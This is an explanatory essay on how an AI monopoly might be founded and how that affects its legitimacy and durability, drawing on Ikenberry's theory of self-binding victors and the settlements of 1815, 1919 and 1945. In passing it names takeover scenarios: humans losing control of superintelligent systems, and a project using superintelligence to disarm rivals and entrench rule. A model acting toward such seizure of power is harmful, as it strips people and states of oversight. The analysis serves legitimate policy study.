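# How the founding of an AI monopoly affects its legitimacy and durability

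## What an AI monopoly is and three ways one could be founded

An AI monopoly is the only organisation allowed, or the only one able, to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. The idea comes from the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some writers on AI policy think such systems are too dangerous for rivals to build in competition and want one organisation to do the work. Others fear that a single organisation would be more dangerous than the competition. How the monopoly is founded may affect whether states and citizens accept its rule, and how long its founding terms last.

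No AI monopoly exists as of December 2026. Several companies build the most advanced ("frontier") systems, and they treat one another as competitors, both within and across national borders (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). Claims about how a monopoly would behave are therefore inferences from theory, older institutions or written proposals.

An AI monopoly can be exclusive by law or in practice. Under a legal monopoly, a rule forbids everyone else to build. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a monopoly of this kind, in which the consortium would be the world's only advanced AI facility. Under a practical monopoly, others may be free to try but cannot catch up. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a case in which the US government runs a single AGI project and uses so much of the available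 computing power that nobody else can carry out a frontier training run, the long computation that produces a model. This would affect outsiders almost as a ban would, though the government would not have to nationalise any company.

Both kinds depend on hardware. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips, that a few firms dominate key steps in making them, and that a seller can refuse to supply a buyer. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold because people can copy them. So whoever controls the chips can decide who builds AI. That control may weaken over time. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, so a ban above a fixed amount would gradually stop covering the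 systems it was meant to cover. A legal monopoly could then stop being a factual one even though the treaty had not changed. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose to keep lowering the threshold.

Most proposals for international AI bodies are more modest than a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. None of these needs to be the only developer to do its job.

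### The case for a monopoly and the case against

The argument for an AI monopoly starts from the dangers of a race to build AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of systems more intelligent than themselves. They recommend safety work and cooperation, not a monopoly, but advocates of a monopoly have similar worries. Safer designs tend to be slower to build and less capable, a disadvantage that Hausenloy and colleagues call a "safety tax". A developer can accept this disadvantage without losing ground only if it has no competitors.

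Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organisation that works on the arrival of AGI, gives most weight to the extra time a monopoly could allow. AI may come to speed up AI research in a self-reinforcing way (an "intelligence explosion"), and Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months during such a period could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also hold back particularly dangerous uses of AI and favour harmless ones. Protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run a copy, should be easier too. How much easier depends on who runs the project, since Forethought thinks a multinational project, with its larger number of participants, might be less secure than one run by the United States alone.

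The main objection to an AI monopoly is that it concentrates power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a US-led project with allies, but still describes the change as going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single state that joined it. Sastry and colleagues list centralised power among the risks of controlling chips. Lesser objections include bureaucracy, less innovation, and fewer independent groups trying different approaches to safety.

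Advocates of an AI monopoly point out that power over AI is already concentrated in the few companies that can pay for frontier training. But those companies can still expose, outbid and outbuild one another. A monopoly has no rivals, which lets it slow down but also removes this check on its power. Any restraint must come from elsewhere, mainly from the terms on which its founders set it up and from the willingness of others to insist on those terms. How a monopoly is founded therefore deserves attention separately from whether having one is a good idea.

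### Three founding routes

Rival powers could found a monopoly by consent. For example, the United States and China could sign a treaty that closes their own frontier projects and hands the work to a joint laboratory, and other states could sign after them. MAGIC is a published version of this idea. A narrow coalition could also found one, as in Forethought's design, where the United States and eight allies would start the project and invite other countries to join later. Or one actor could impose a monopoly. A government could reach superintelligence well before anyone else, use that decisive lead to sabotage competing laboratories, and announce that nobody else may build it. Rendall and colleagues describe this kind of change as a move from anarchy to hierarchy. In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states.

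Real cases would mix these. Hausenloy and colleagues want a treaty open to all nations, but they expect a few powerful states to champion it with an initial coalition, and they would have members deny advanced chips to states that stay out. Forethought's coalition would invite outsiders to join, but it would exclude from AI-related trade any country that keeps training frontier models. A monopoly can also change after its founding. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government, and that a consortium of governments would be somewhat harder for outsiders to hold in check than one country. A voluntary coalition of allies could therefore end up ruling states that never joined.

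A signature on a treaty is therefore weak evidence of consent. A better guide is what each signatory could have had by refusing (its outside option). If refusal meant losing access to chips and to a technology as important as AI, a government might sign a treaty it resented. Agreement and imposition differ by degree, so one state can sign the same treaty more freely than another.

### Legitimacy

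*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule. Its officials then have moral grounds for making rules and seeking compliance, and the people under those rules have a moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they disapprove of a particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has this kind of reason. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense, or has perceived legitimacy, if people widely believe that it has the right to rule. An institution can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, propaganda could make an abusive AI monopoly popular, and a well-run one could lose the public's trust after a single accident.

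Buchanan and Keohane, a philosopher and a political scientist, set the normative standard below full justice. People disagree too much about what justice requires, and if everyone withheld support from every unjust institution there would be few left to improve matters. They propose three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence.
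- Comparative benefit: it provides goods that states could not otherwise obtain. A feasible alternative that would bring significantly greater benefits, at a tolerable cost of transition and without serious injustice, puts its claim in doubt.
- Institutional integrity: there is no gross and repeated gap between its conduct and its declared procedures or goals. Their example of failure is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program of the 1990s, in which more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

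The more of these criteria an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. The criteria are presumptive, and Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions when the alternative to a flawed institution is bad enough.

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their three criteria for bodies like the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, which generally do not wield coercive power. They deliberately set aside a stronger notion of legitimacy, familiar from theories of the state, under which a ruler may use force to keep other actors out of its domain. An AI monopoly would claim a very similar right, so the three criteria are probably a minimum for it. A body could meet all three without having earned the right to close down everyone else's laboratories.

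A monopoly that has shut down all its competitors could pass the comparative benefit test simply because it has left no feasible alternatives to compare it with. It is fairer to compare it with the arrangements that were available at its founding.

Outsiders also need information to apply any of the criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore suggest openness as a substitute test. An institution that persistently refuses outsiders the information they need is presumed illegitimate. But tight secrecy is one of the main attractions of a single AI project. Its designers would have to keep the weights secret while letting critics see how the project makes decisions and whom it benefits, which is hard when the decisions concern what the models can do.

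States may accept a body for its procedures, because they agreed to its creation or have a fair part in its decisions, or for its results, because it delivers something they want. Buchanan and Keohane think neither is enough alone. The consent of tyrannies cannot confer a right those governments do not have, and a weak democracy that joins the WTO because staying out would be ruinous has hardly consented freely. Buchanan and Keohane still treat the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights as a presumptive requirement. Good results do not excuse human rights abuses. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the criteria to places with neither a strong government nor a genuine democratic public, which also describes the world as a whole.

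A monopoly founded by consent can base its legitimacy on both that consent and its results from the start, whereas an imposed monopoly can point only to its results, at least at first, and has to keep producing them.

### Durability

In the simplest sense, an institution is durable if it survives. It can also be durable by continuing to do its job or by keeping to the terms its founders agreed on, and it can do one of these without the others.

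Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined which international economic organisations since 1950 were working and which were merely surviving. She counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its stated goals, and about 52% did. Around 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what she calls zombies, with offices open and some activity but little progress. The Arab Maghreb Union, a 1988 economic agreement among North African states, is an example. It went dormant four months after its founding because of an uprising in Algeria. Meetings continued until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and a 2001 attempt to revive the union collapsed when the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. Its members did not meet in full again until 2012. A dataset that records only whether an organisation exists would show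 the union as present throughout.

The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, benefited from departing from its original purpose. It achieved little in trade, but after turning to security in 1990 it built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Inactivity is not always a sign of failure either. Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that a stagnant organisation that still holds meetings preserves its legal authority and its members' habit of coordinating, and can recover when political conditions improve.

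The failure of an AI monopoly could do more harm than the failure of these organisations. When the Arab Maghreb Union stopped working, its members mostly lost an opportunity. If an AI monopoly stopped working, it would keep its treaty and headquarters while others built frontier systems outside it, perhaps in secret, and states relying on the ban might learn of this late. It may be even worse if a monopoly survives and does excellent technical work but drops the promises about votes and shared benefits that persuaded others to accept it.

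### Why acceptance might matter, and why it might not

People usually expect the founding to affect durability because it affects how much the monopoly must spend on enforcement. Buchanan and Keohane observe that an institution's ability to do its work may depend on whether those under its rules regard them as binding and whether others leave it alone. Governments that accept an AI monopoly's ban will police their own data centres and report suspicious purchases of chips. If they don't accept it, the monopoly must pay to find and punish violations that people are trying to hide. Punishment also gives the excluded a grievance. Forethought expects that states facing the prospect of a world government that excludes them would be more likely to steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project physically. The monopoly would then need even more enforcement.

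Buchanan and Keohane suggest that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on interest or fear, because interests change and threats are not always credible. They offer this as plausible psychology and give no data for it.

The rival view is that a monopoly with enough power doesn't need to be accepted. The argument above assumes that enforcement takes a lot of people and resources, and advanced AI might greatly reduce what it takes. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Forethought imagines a first superintelligence project that automates more than 99% of the economy, quickly builds its own army and disarms every other military power without bloodshed. Such a project would need very little from anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly suggests that AI could make dictatorships permanently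 stable, with surveillance and automated administration doing the work that once required willing people.

The rival view depends on the lead it assumes, and Rendall and colleagues report serious doubts about that lead. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A monopolist that could lose its lead would need other people's cooperation after all, perhaps just when it had given them most reason to refuse. If the lead proved permanent, the monopoly would survive whether or not anyone accepted it. But nobody outside could then make it keep its founding terms, so they would last only as long as the ruler, or whoever succeeded it, chose to honour them.

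## Why a victor might bind its own power

A ruler who can ignore the founding terms may still have selfish reasons to keep them. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry describes such reasons in *After Victory* (2001), a study of what states do after winning a major war. He does not discuss AI, but the first government to reach superintelligence would resemble a victor in that it would suddenly hold far more power than anyone else and have to decide what to do with it.

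Ikenberry calls the victor's sudden strength a "windfall". The war has destroyed the old rules, and the victor has three broad choices. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that other states support.

Weaker states hesitate to join a victor's order because they fear that the victor could dominate or abandon them afterwards. To win them over, the victor agrees to work through institutions whose rules also limit its own conduct. Ikenberry calls this form of self-binding "strategic restraint". In his account, victors would prefer to bind others and remain unconstrained themselves, but they accept limits because they can't get lasting cooperation without them.

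In his preface to the 2019 edition (also in the Polish translation, *Po zwycięstwie*, 2023), Ikenberry explains what each side gains. The leader spends less on enforcement because others are more willing to support the order. It also gains benefits that can continue after its power has faded. His example is the International Monetary Fund, which he thinks strengthens and prolongs American economic influence. The weaker states get a leader that behaves better than it otherwise would, and regular channels for influencing it ("voice opportunities").

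Weaker states may settle with the leader even if they expect it to decline and could hold out for better terms later. Ikenberry argues that they need help now to rebuild after the war, and that they may be able to renegotiate once they are stronger. The leader, meanwhile, has more power than it needs today and wants to save some of it for the future. The two sides can strike a bargain because they want their benefits at different times.

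### Three kinds of order

Ikenberry distinguishes three kinds of international order by what keeps power in check. In a balance-of-power order, states restrain one another by arming and forming alliances, which change as threats change. In a hegemonic order, one state is much stronger than the rest and controls them with rewards and threats. In a constitutional order, agreed rules and institutions limit what any state, including the strongest, can do with an advantage.

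In a domestic election, a constitutional order limits what the winner can do. The winning party can raise taxes, but it can't cancel the next election or jail its opponents. The losers can accept defeat because they have not lost everything and may win next time. Ikenberry describes this as limiting the "returns to power". Roland (2003), in a review of Ikenberry's book, quotes his view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions".

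An AI monopoly rules out a balance of power, at least in AI itself. It could still be either hegemonic or constitutional, with the same laboratory and the same ban on competitors in both cases. Under a hegemonic monopoly, the holder might give its best models to friendly governments and threaten to cut off the others. Under a constitutional one, cutting off a member might require a vote that the holder could lose.

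Real orders mix these types. Ikenberry says orders can be more or less constitutional, and that none of the major postwar settlements fully fits his model, though the 1945 settlement comes closest. He later described the American-led order as a hierarchy with liberal features.

### When victors can bind themselves

Ikenberry argues that a leading state is more likely to bind its own power when it is much stronger than the others and when the states involved are democracies.

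A leader that is far more powerful than other states can more easily give up some gains now for larger gains later, and it has more to offer in return for their agreement. The weaker states have more to fear from such a leader, so they have more reason to want rules that protect them from domination or abandonment. If the states were nearly equal, the leader would have little to trade, and the others could protect themselves through ordinary alliances.

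Democracy matters because a promise to accept limits means little if the leader can quietly drop it. Ikenberry argues that democracies are better able to enter binding institutions and that those institutions are harder to undo. Policy debates in a democracy are fairly open, so foreign governments can see a change coming and try to influence it, whereas an autocrat can change course alone. His example is Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose personal and eccentric foreign policy showed how little binding was possible among the mostly undemocratic powers of 1815.

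Ikenberry's argument relies on open politics, and this condition creates difficulties for founding an AI monopoly by either consent or coalition. If the United States and China founded one together, at least one founder would lack open politics. A coalition of democracies would do better, but it would lose part of its advantage if the project were secret, because allies can't easily influence decisions that the host government hides from its own legislature.

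### How institutions become costly to leave

The limits a victor places on its own power need to last long enough to reassure others. Ikenberry argues that they can last because institutions become harder to leave over time. He relies on path dependence, the idea that early choices make some later choices much harder.

Institutions can become harder to leave or replace over time, a pattern that economists and political scientists call "increasing returns". States train staff, change their laws and give up alternatives to take part in an institution, and much of this investment is worthless outside it. Companies, ministries and groups of voters also adapt to the arrangement, and those that benefit resist any leader who wants to withdraw. An institution may also become more useful as more states use it and the links between them multiply, so a new rival has to match benefits that took years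 to build.

Suppose thirty countries join an AI monopoly and close their own frontier projects. After ten years, their hospitals and tax offices run on its models, and their safety laws refer to its tests. A country that left would have to replace all of this, hire engineers it no longer has and find chips. Its hospitals would probably lobby against leaving. Leaving would be much easier for the country that hosts the monopoly's computers and model weights, because it could expel the foreign staff and carry on. The monopoly might therefore become hard to leave for every member except the host, whose departure the others fear most.

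Founders could try to correct this imbalance by spreading out the resources the monopoly needs. Ikenberry's preface describes how France used the European Coal and Steel Community to guard against a revived Germany. The community put industries needed to make arms under joint control, which made it hard for Germany to rearm alone. An AI monopoly could similarly divide its chips among several countries, so that no host could train the next model by itself.

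Ikenberry has become more cautious about how strongly institutions bind. In the strong version of his theory, the leading state is so embedded in the order that it cannot make a drastic break. After the Iraq war he found a weaker version more plausible, in which the leader can break the rules but loses legitimacy and cooperation when it does. He now describes binding more as a political process than as a set of constitutional limits. States share an institution, argue there and gradually accept one another's influence. In 2018, during Donald Trump's first presidency, he conceded that increasing returns looked somewhat fanciful and that his theory had neglected domestic politics. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, had doubted from the start that binding institutions effectively limit a hegemon.

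### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows when the bargain pays for the leader. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Ikenberry.

Suppose there are 100 units of benefit to divide in each period, which might be a few years long. An unbound leader takes 80 units in each of the first three periods. By then the other states have recovered and joined forces against it, and its share falls to 20 permanently. A bound leader takes 60 in every period, because the others have less reason to resist.

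Whether a leader chooses to bind its own power depends on how much it cares about the future. Economists measure this with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, the leader values 100 units in the next period as much as 90 units today. A leader who expects to lose office soon may have a much lower d.

Binding costs the leader 20 units in each of the first three periods and gains it 40 units in every period after that. It pays when the later gains, discounted, are worth more than the early losses:

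40(d³ + d⁴ + d⁵ + …) > 20(1 + d + d²)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) simplifies this to 40d³ > 20(1 − d³), which holds when d³ exceeds one third, so binding is the better choice when d is above about 0.69. With d at 0.9, binding is worth 600 units in today's terms and domination about 363. With d at 0.5, binding is worth 120 and domination 145, so an impatient leader would dominate even though it knows that others will eventually resist.

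The bound leader gets 60 units "for ever" only if the institutions still work after it has weakened. If the others used their new strength to cut its share to 40 from the fourth period on, d would have to exceed about 0.79 for binding to remain the better choice. This is why Ikenberry's claim that institutions become hard to leave matters to the leader as well as to the weaker states. The leader gives up power now in return for protection when it is weaker, and it will give up less if that protection might not last.

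The result also depends on how long an unbound leader could keep its lead. In the table, only the length of the lead changes, and the shares stay at their original values.

| Periods before the unbound leader's share falls to 20 | Binding pays if d is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.96 |
| The share never falls | Binding never pays |

The last row, where the lead never decays, matters most for AI. An unbound leader keeps 80 units in every period and a bound leader gets 60, so binding is worse however patient the leader is.

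### A lead that does not end

Ikenberry's argument therefore works only if the leader expects to decline or expects resistance to be damaging. Both reasons appear in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC the Athenians besieged the neutral island of Melos and demanded that it surrender and pay tribute. As Ikenberry retells the exchange, the Melians answered that Athens would be weak one day and would then want others to respect rules of fair treatment. They also said an attack would turn other states against Athens now, because those states would fear being next. The Athenians thought mercy would make them look weak to their empire, and they destroyed the city. Ikenberry finds the Melians' argument more convincing.

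A lasting AI lead would make the Melians' first argument irrelevant. After a war, the victor's advantage comes partly from other countries' exhaustion, and it shrinks as they recover. An AI lead could instead grow, through an intelligence explosion or because the leader stops others from catching up. In Ikenberry's theory, a larger power gap makes binding more likely, but he has in mind a leader whose advantage will shrink. If the gap is large enough to sustain itself, the leader has less reason to accept limits now to protect its position later.

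According to Ikenberry's preface, something like this belief has already influenced policy. Some officials in George W. Bush's administration thought American dominance might be self-sustaining. Ikenberry points out that if they were right, partners and international legitimacy would seem much less valuable. The United States did not have a permanent lead, but a government can act on the belief that it has one even when the belief is wrong.

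The Melians' second argument could still hold if the lead were permanent, because resistance can use up the leader's resources even when it has no hope of winning. Suppose the unbound leader in the worked example keeps 80 units for ever but has to use some of them to guard its laboratories, inspect foreign data centres and put down revolts. If this takes more than 20 units in every period, even an impatient leader does better by binding itself. Ikenberry reports Chalmers Johnson's forecast that America's resentful junior partners would take revenge and bring down what Johnson regarded as an American empire.

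A large enough lead might prevent resistance, though. Ikenberry discusses a rival explanation for why other powers did not join forces against the United States after the Cold War, which is that American power was too great for opposition to work. On this view, peace does not show that the leader has restrained itself. Automated surveillance and policing would make resistance harder still. Cooperation might also be worth less to a leader with a highly automated economy, which may gain little from other people's work. In the example, a bound leader with a 60% share would do better than a permanent dominator only if cooperation raised the total from 100 units to more than about 133.

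A leader that is sure of a permanent, easily enforced lead has no selfish reason to limit its own power. It could still want to do so for moral reasons, or because the people running it fear what their successors or colleagues would do with unlimited power. Ikenberry's theory does little to explain these motives, because it mostly treats the leading state as a single actor with a single interest.

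However, the leader may doubt that its dominance will last, and modest doubt can be enough to make binding itself worthwhile. Suppose that after each period there is a fixed chance that the unbound leader's share drops permanently from 80 to 20. If the discount factor d is 0.9, the leader does better by binding itself when that chance is above about 5.6%. If d is 0.99, the threshold is about half a percent. So if the leader takes seriously Fearon's doubts about whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents, it has a reason to offer limits that would reassure others.

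Before the race is decided, each competitor may expect to lose, and even the front-runner may doubt that its lead will last, so all of them have something to gain from rules that would restrain the winner. Those doubts may disappear once one project is far ahead, so states that want binding terms would do better to ask for them early. They would still face the commitment problem, because a front-runner that accepted limits while it was unsure of winning could regret them once it had won.

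## What the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 achieved

Ikenberry tests his theory on the peace settlements that followed the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. He argues that in 1648 and 1713 the leading states mainly divided and balanced power. From 1815 onwards the leading state also tried to tie the great powers together through institutions. Its proposals became more ambitious each time, but the results did not improve as steadily.

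### 1815: the victors let France back in

No single state dominated Europe after Napoleon's defeat. Britain had the strongest navy and the most money, Russia had the largest army, and Austria and Prussia were also great powers. Britain could not have dictated terms on the Continent, although Ikenberry treats it as the leading state.

The four victors of 1815 promised to meet and consult on matters that concerned them all, which historians call the Concert of Europe. A proposed general guarantee, under which the powers would have defended the settlement together, failed. Ikenberry blames this mainly on the governments' inability to make binding commitments. The Concert remained a habit of consultation, with no votes, staff or headquarters.

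After defeating France in 1815, the victors cut it back to roughly its borders of 1790, charged it 700 million francs and stationed troops on its soil. But they left a French king to govern it, and in 1818 they withdrew the troops early and admitted France to their consultations. To explain the reasoning, Ikenberry quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that statesmen had come to believe that "menacing states could best be contained by keeping close ties on them".

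Regular congresses stopped in the early 1820s, partly because Britain refused to help put down revolutions in other countries, but the great powers kept consulting each other for much longer. The historian J. M. Roberts, in *Pushing Restraint* (2001), a review of Ikenberry's book, credits the Concert with managing the "Eastern Question", the rivalry over the declining Ottoman Empire, for about half a century without a major war. The historian Robert Kagan accepts that the Concert spared Europe a continent-wide war for a century, according to Meduza's *Трамп разрушает прежний мир — и возвращает его в XIX век* (2026), a Russian summary of his recent essay. But he points to the many smaller wars, including the Crimean War of 1853–56 and the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, that killed or injured hundreds of thousands and moved borders.

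### 1919: the leader stays out

The United States came out of the First World War as the richest country and a creditor of its own allies. Roberts points out that demobilisation dissolved its military power almost overnight, when the peace talks had hardly begun. Its partners still found American power worrying, and by 1922 it concerned the British government more than Japanese power did, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

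President Woodrow Wilson proposed a League of Nations whose members, including the victors, would promise to protect one another's territory and independence. The United States never joined, because the treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate and fell seven votes short in the last vote, in March 1920, with 49 senators in favor and 35 against.

France lost a security guarantee as well as a fellow member. It had dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for a British and American promise to defend it against a German attack. The American president could not give that guarantee without the Senate, which never approved it. The British promise lapsed as a result, while France's concession remained in place.

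Germany had no real part in drafting the Treaty of Versailles. The victors took territory and all its colonies, capped its army at 100,000 men, demanded reparations and kept it out of the League of Nations until 1926. Germany left the League in 1933, after Hitler came to power. Roberts complains that Ikenberry passes over the separate treaties with Germany's allies. One of them, the Treaty of Sèvres with the Ottoman Empire, failed even sooner. Turkish nationalists fought it, and the victors had to negotiate a replacement in 1923.

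The 1919 order lasted 20 years before the next world war. The League of Nations formally existed until 1946, but in its last years it was much like the institutions Gray calls zombies.

Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach in 1919 because the main Western powers were democracies. He blames the failure on Wilson's stubborn ideas about law and institutions, clumsy use of American power and conflicts among the allies. Roberts is more doubtful about democracies, recalling how often nineteenth-century European statesmen despaired of British governments that could not bind their successors. The Senate's vote against the treaty supports part of each view. Other governments could follow the American debate and see trouble coming, as Ikenberry's theory predicts, but this did not help them. A promise that needs a two-thirds vote is hard to get, but once passed it is much more reliable than a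 president's word.

### 1945: surrender first and consent later

American output, measured in constant 1939 dollars, grew from $89 billion in 1939 to $135 billion in 1945, while the war ruined most other industrial countries. These figures come from a book by the historian Paul Kennedy, as reproduced in *rise and fall of great powers* by the blogger kwharbaugh (2005). Kennedy calls American power in 1945 "artificially high", as Britain's was in 1815, because so many other countries were exhausted. But Roberts notes that the United States had no answer to the Red Army's control of Eastern Europe, so it could build its order only in the West.

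Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and an alliance with Japan. NATO did most to reassure the Europeans. Each member promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, which was close to the guarantee France had failed to get in 1919. The Americans kept as much freedom of action as they could, but Ikenberry points out that the institutions still set some limits on them.

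The Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Germany and Japan. They occupied both countries, put wartime leaders on trial and rebuilt the governments, and American officials drafted much of Japan's new constitution. The defeated had no say in any of this. Their consent came later, in stages. West Germans elected a parliament in 1949, and their government joined NATO in 1955. Japan signed a peace treaty and a security treaty with the United States on the same day in 1951, and the occupation ended the next year.

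The governments that signed the first of these agreements were not very free to refuse. The occupiers had helped to create those governments, and Japan's alternative to the security treaty was probably a longer occupation. Better evidence of consent came once refusing was easier, as when Germany stayed in NATO after reuniting in 1990. An imposed monopoly on AI might also win real consent in time, but only if the people under it regained enough independence to refuse.

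### Whether self-binding made the difference

The three cases differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| | After 1815 | After 1919 | After 1945, in the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the leading state accepted | Consultation | None through the League | Alliance promises and shared institutions |
| Occupation of the defeated | Part of France, 3 years | The Rhineland, until 1930 | The whole of Germany and Japan |
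| Shared enemy | Fear of France and of revolution, which faded | None that the victors agreed on | The Soviet Union, until 1991 |
| Money from the leading state | Little after the peace | Private loans, with war debts to repay | Large grants and loans |
| Years before the main parties fought one another | 39 | 20 | 81 so far |

The order with the most self-binding has lasted longest, and the one with the least ended soonest. But occupation, a shared enemy and American money fit this pattern almost as well, and three cases are too few to separate four possible causes. Looking at what happened within each case helps to tell them apart.

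Occupation cannot explain why Britain and France accepted American leadership, because the United States did not occupy them. The Soviet Union occupied eastern Germany and won little loyalty there. It used tanks against an uprising in 1953, and in 1961 the East German government built a wall to stop its citizens leaving. Occupation gave the Western Allies a chance to rebuild Germany and Japan, but it did not guarantee that either country would want to remain their ally.

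The shared enemy is a more serious rival explanation. Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to judge, so he treats the years after it as the test. If fear of the Soviet Union had held the West together, NATO should have weakened when the Soviet Union disappeared. Instead it took in new members, which is good evidence that institutions can outlive the threat that helped to create them. It is weaker evidence about the founding, because without a Soviet threat in 1949 the Senate might have rejected NATO much as it had rejected the League.

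American wealth mattered too, but the United States was already the richest country in 1919, when it insisted that its allies repay their war loans. After 1945 it gave away billions. This greater willingness to spend on others is hard to separate from self-restraint. Kagan, in Meduza's summary, describes a "grand bargain" in which allies accepted American dominance because they trusted the United States to protect them and not to exploit them.

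Another possibility is that self-binding is real but other causes come first. The political scientist Henry Nau argues this in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters by Jervis, Nau and Schweller. He says the primary causes are Ikenberry's own two conditions, a large power gap and democratic governments. Nau adds a third factor, whether governments share a view of what makes rule legitimate. That would help explain why Austria, Prussia and Russia, all conservative monarchies, could work together after 1815 without being democracies. Schweller doubts that shared values have that much effect, because liberal democracies have been isolationist at some times and interventionist at others. The events of 1919–20 support him, since democracy did not keep the United States, Britain and France together.

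### Schweller's objection

Schweller argues that Ikenberry's idea of binding institutions contradicts itself. Either strong states control an institution, in which case it can bind only the weak, or the institution is independent of strong states and lacks the power to bind them. In his view, the West was united because the industrial democracies saw little history of American conquest and had no reason to fear it, so they did not need institutions to protect them. On this view, peace made the institutions last, not the other way round. To show how little these institutions constrained the United States, Schweller lists its actions since the Cold War, including enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans.

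One reply, in Ikenberry's book, is that the United States agreed to limits in the 1940s, when it was strongest, and that Western governments kept to the arrangements after their common enemy had gone. Schweller's account has to treat these limits as having no real effect, so it does not easily explain why European governments worked so hard to get them. But Ikenberry came to prefer a weaker version of the theory, which concedes much of the argument by accepting that institutions may not stop a powerful state whose leaders are determined to act.

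Robert Jervis agrees with Schweller about the moment of decision, but thinks institutions have their effect earlier, by changing what governments want and can do. West Germany, for example, did not build nuclear weapons, largely because NATO met many of its needs for security and status, so it had none to use when a crisis came. Jervis sees a similar effect even on the Soviet Union, where in 1981 Mikhail Suslov, one of its strictest ideologues, argued against sending troops into Poland because his country had done so much to build a reputation for peace.

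Jervis concedes that this works less well on the United States, whose power and distance from other countries let it resist. The holder of an AI monopoly would be in a similar position, which would make it harder to restrain.

In his reply, Schweller proposed a test of Jervis's claim. If institutions slowly reshape states, members should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. If members break the rules more often while the leader is clearly declining, the institutions mostly reflected its power.

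### The West and everyone else

Another criticism is that the theory describes relations within the Western order better than that order's relations with the rest of the world. Glaser (2019) makes this criticism of the broader idea of a liberal international order, which he calls inward looking because it deals with how members treat one another but not with how they treat non-members. *Rise and Fall of the Liberal International Order* (2018) similarly distinguishes international orders, which include nearly every country, from bounded orders, which leave out some of the great powers. The Western order of the Cold War was bounded. Roberts noted that China hardly figures in Ikenberry's account of the world after 1989 and does not appear in the index.

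Ikenberry can answer that he limited his main claim about 1945 to the industrial democracies. He went further in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, an interview with Maben (February 2026), where he separated the American-led Western order from a wider order of rules tied to the United Nations as much as to the United States. He thinks the wider order has supporters well outside the West. China wants the trading system to continue because it profits from it, and democracies such as India and Brazil may want a multilateral order that does not force them to choose between Washington and Beijing.

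But a country can want to trade under common rules without accepting anyone's authority. The Western alliance did not need Moscow to regard it as legitimate, while an AI monopoly would have to enforce its ban against countries that never joined. The record since 1945 is therefore useful evidence of how a coalition can hold together, but it gives little reason to think outsiders would obey one.

### What the United States did in 2025 and 2026

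Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the United States has withdrawn from many of the bodies it helped to create. On his first day he ordered it out of the World Health Organization and, for the second time, the Paris climate agreement. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk lists the steps that followed:

- In February 2025 he ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council and funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.
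- In July 2025 his administration announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, from the end of December 2026.
- On 7 January 2026 he told his officials to withdraw from 66 international bodies, of which 31 belong to the United Nations system.

The 66 bodies include UN Women, the UN Population Fund and the UN's climate secretariat, according to the Austrian site Vindobona's *U.S. Foreign Policy in Transition*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of waste, mismanagement and political bias.

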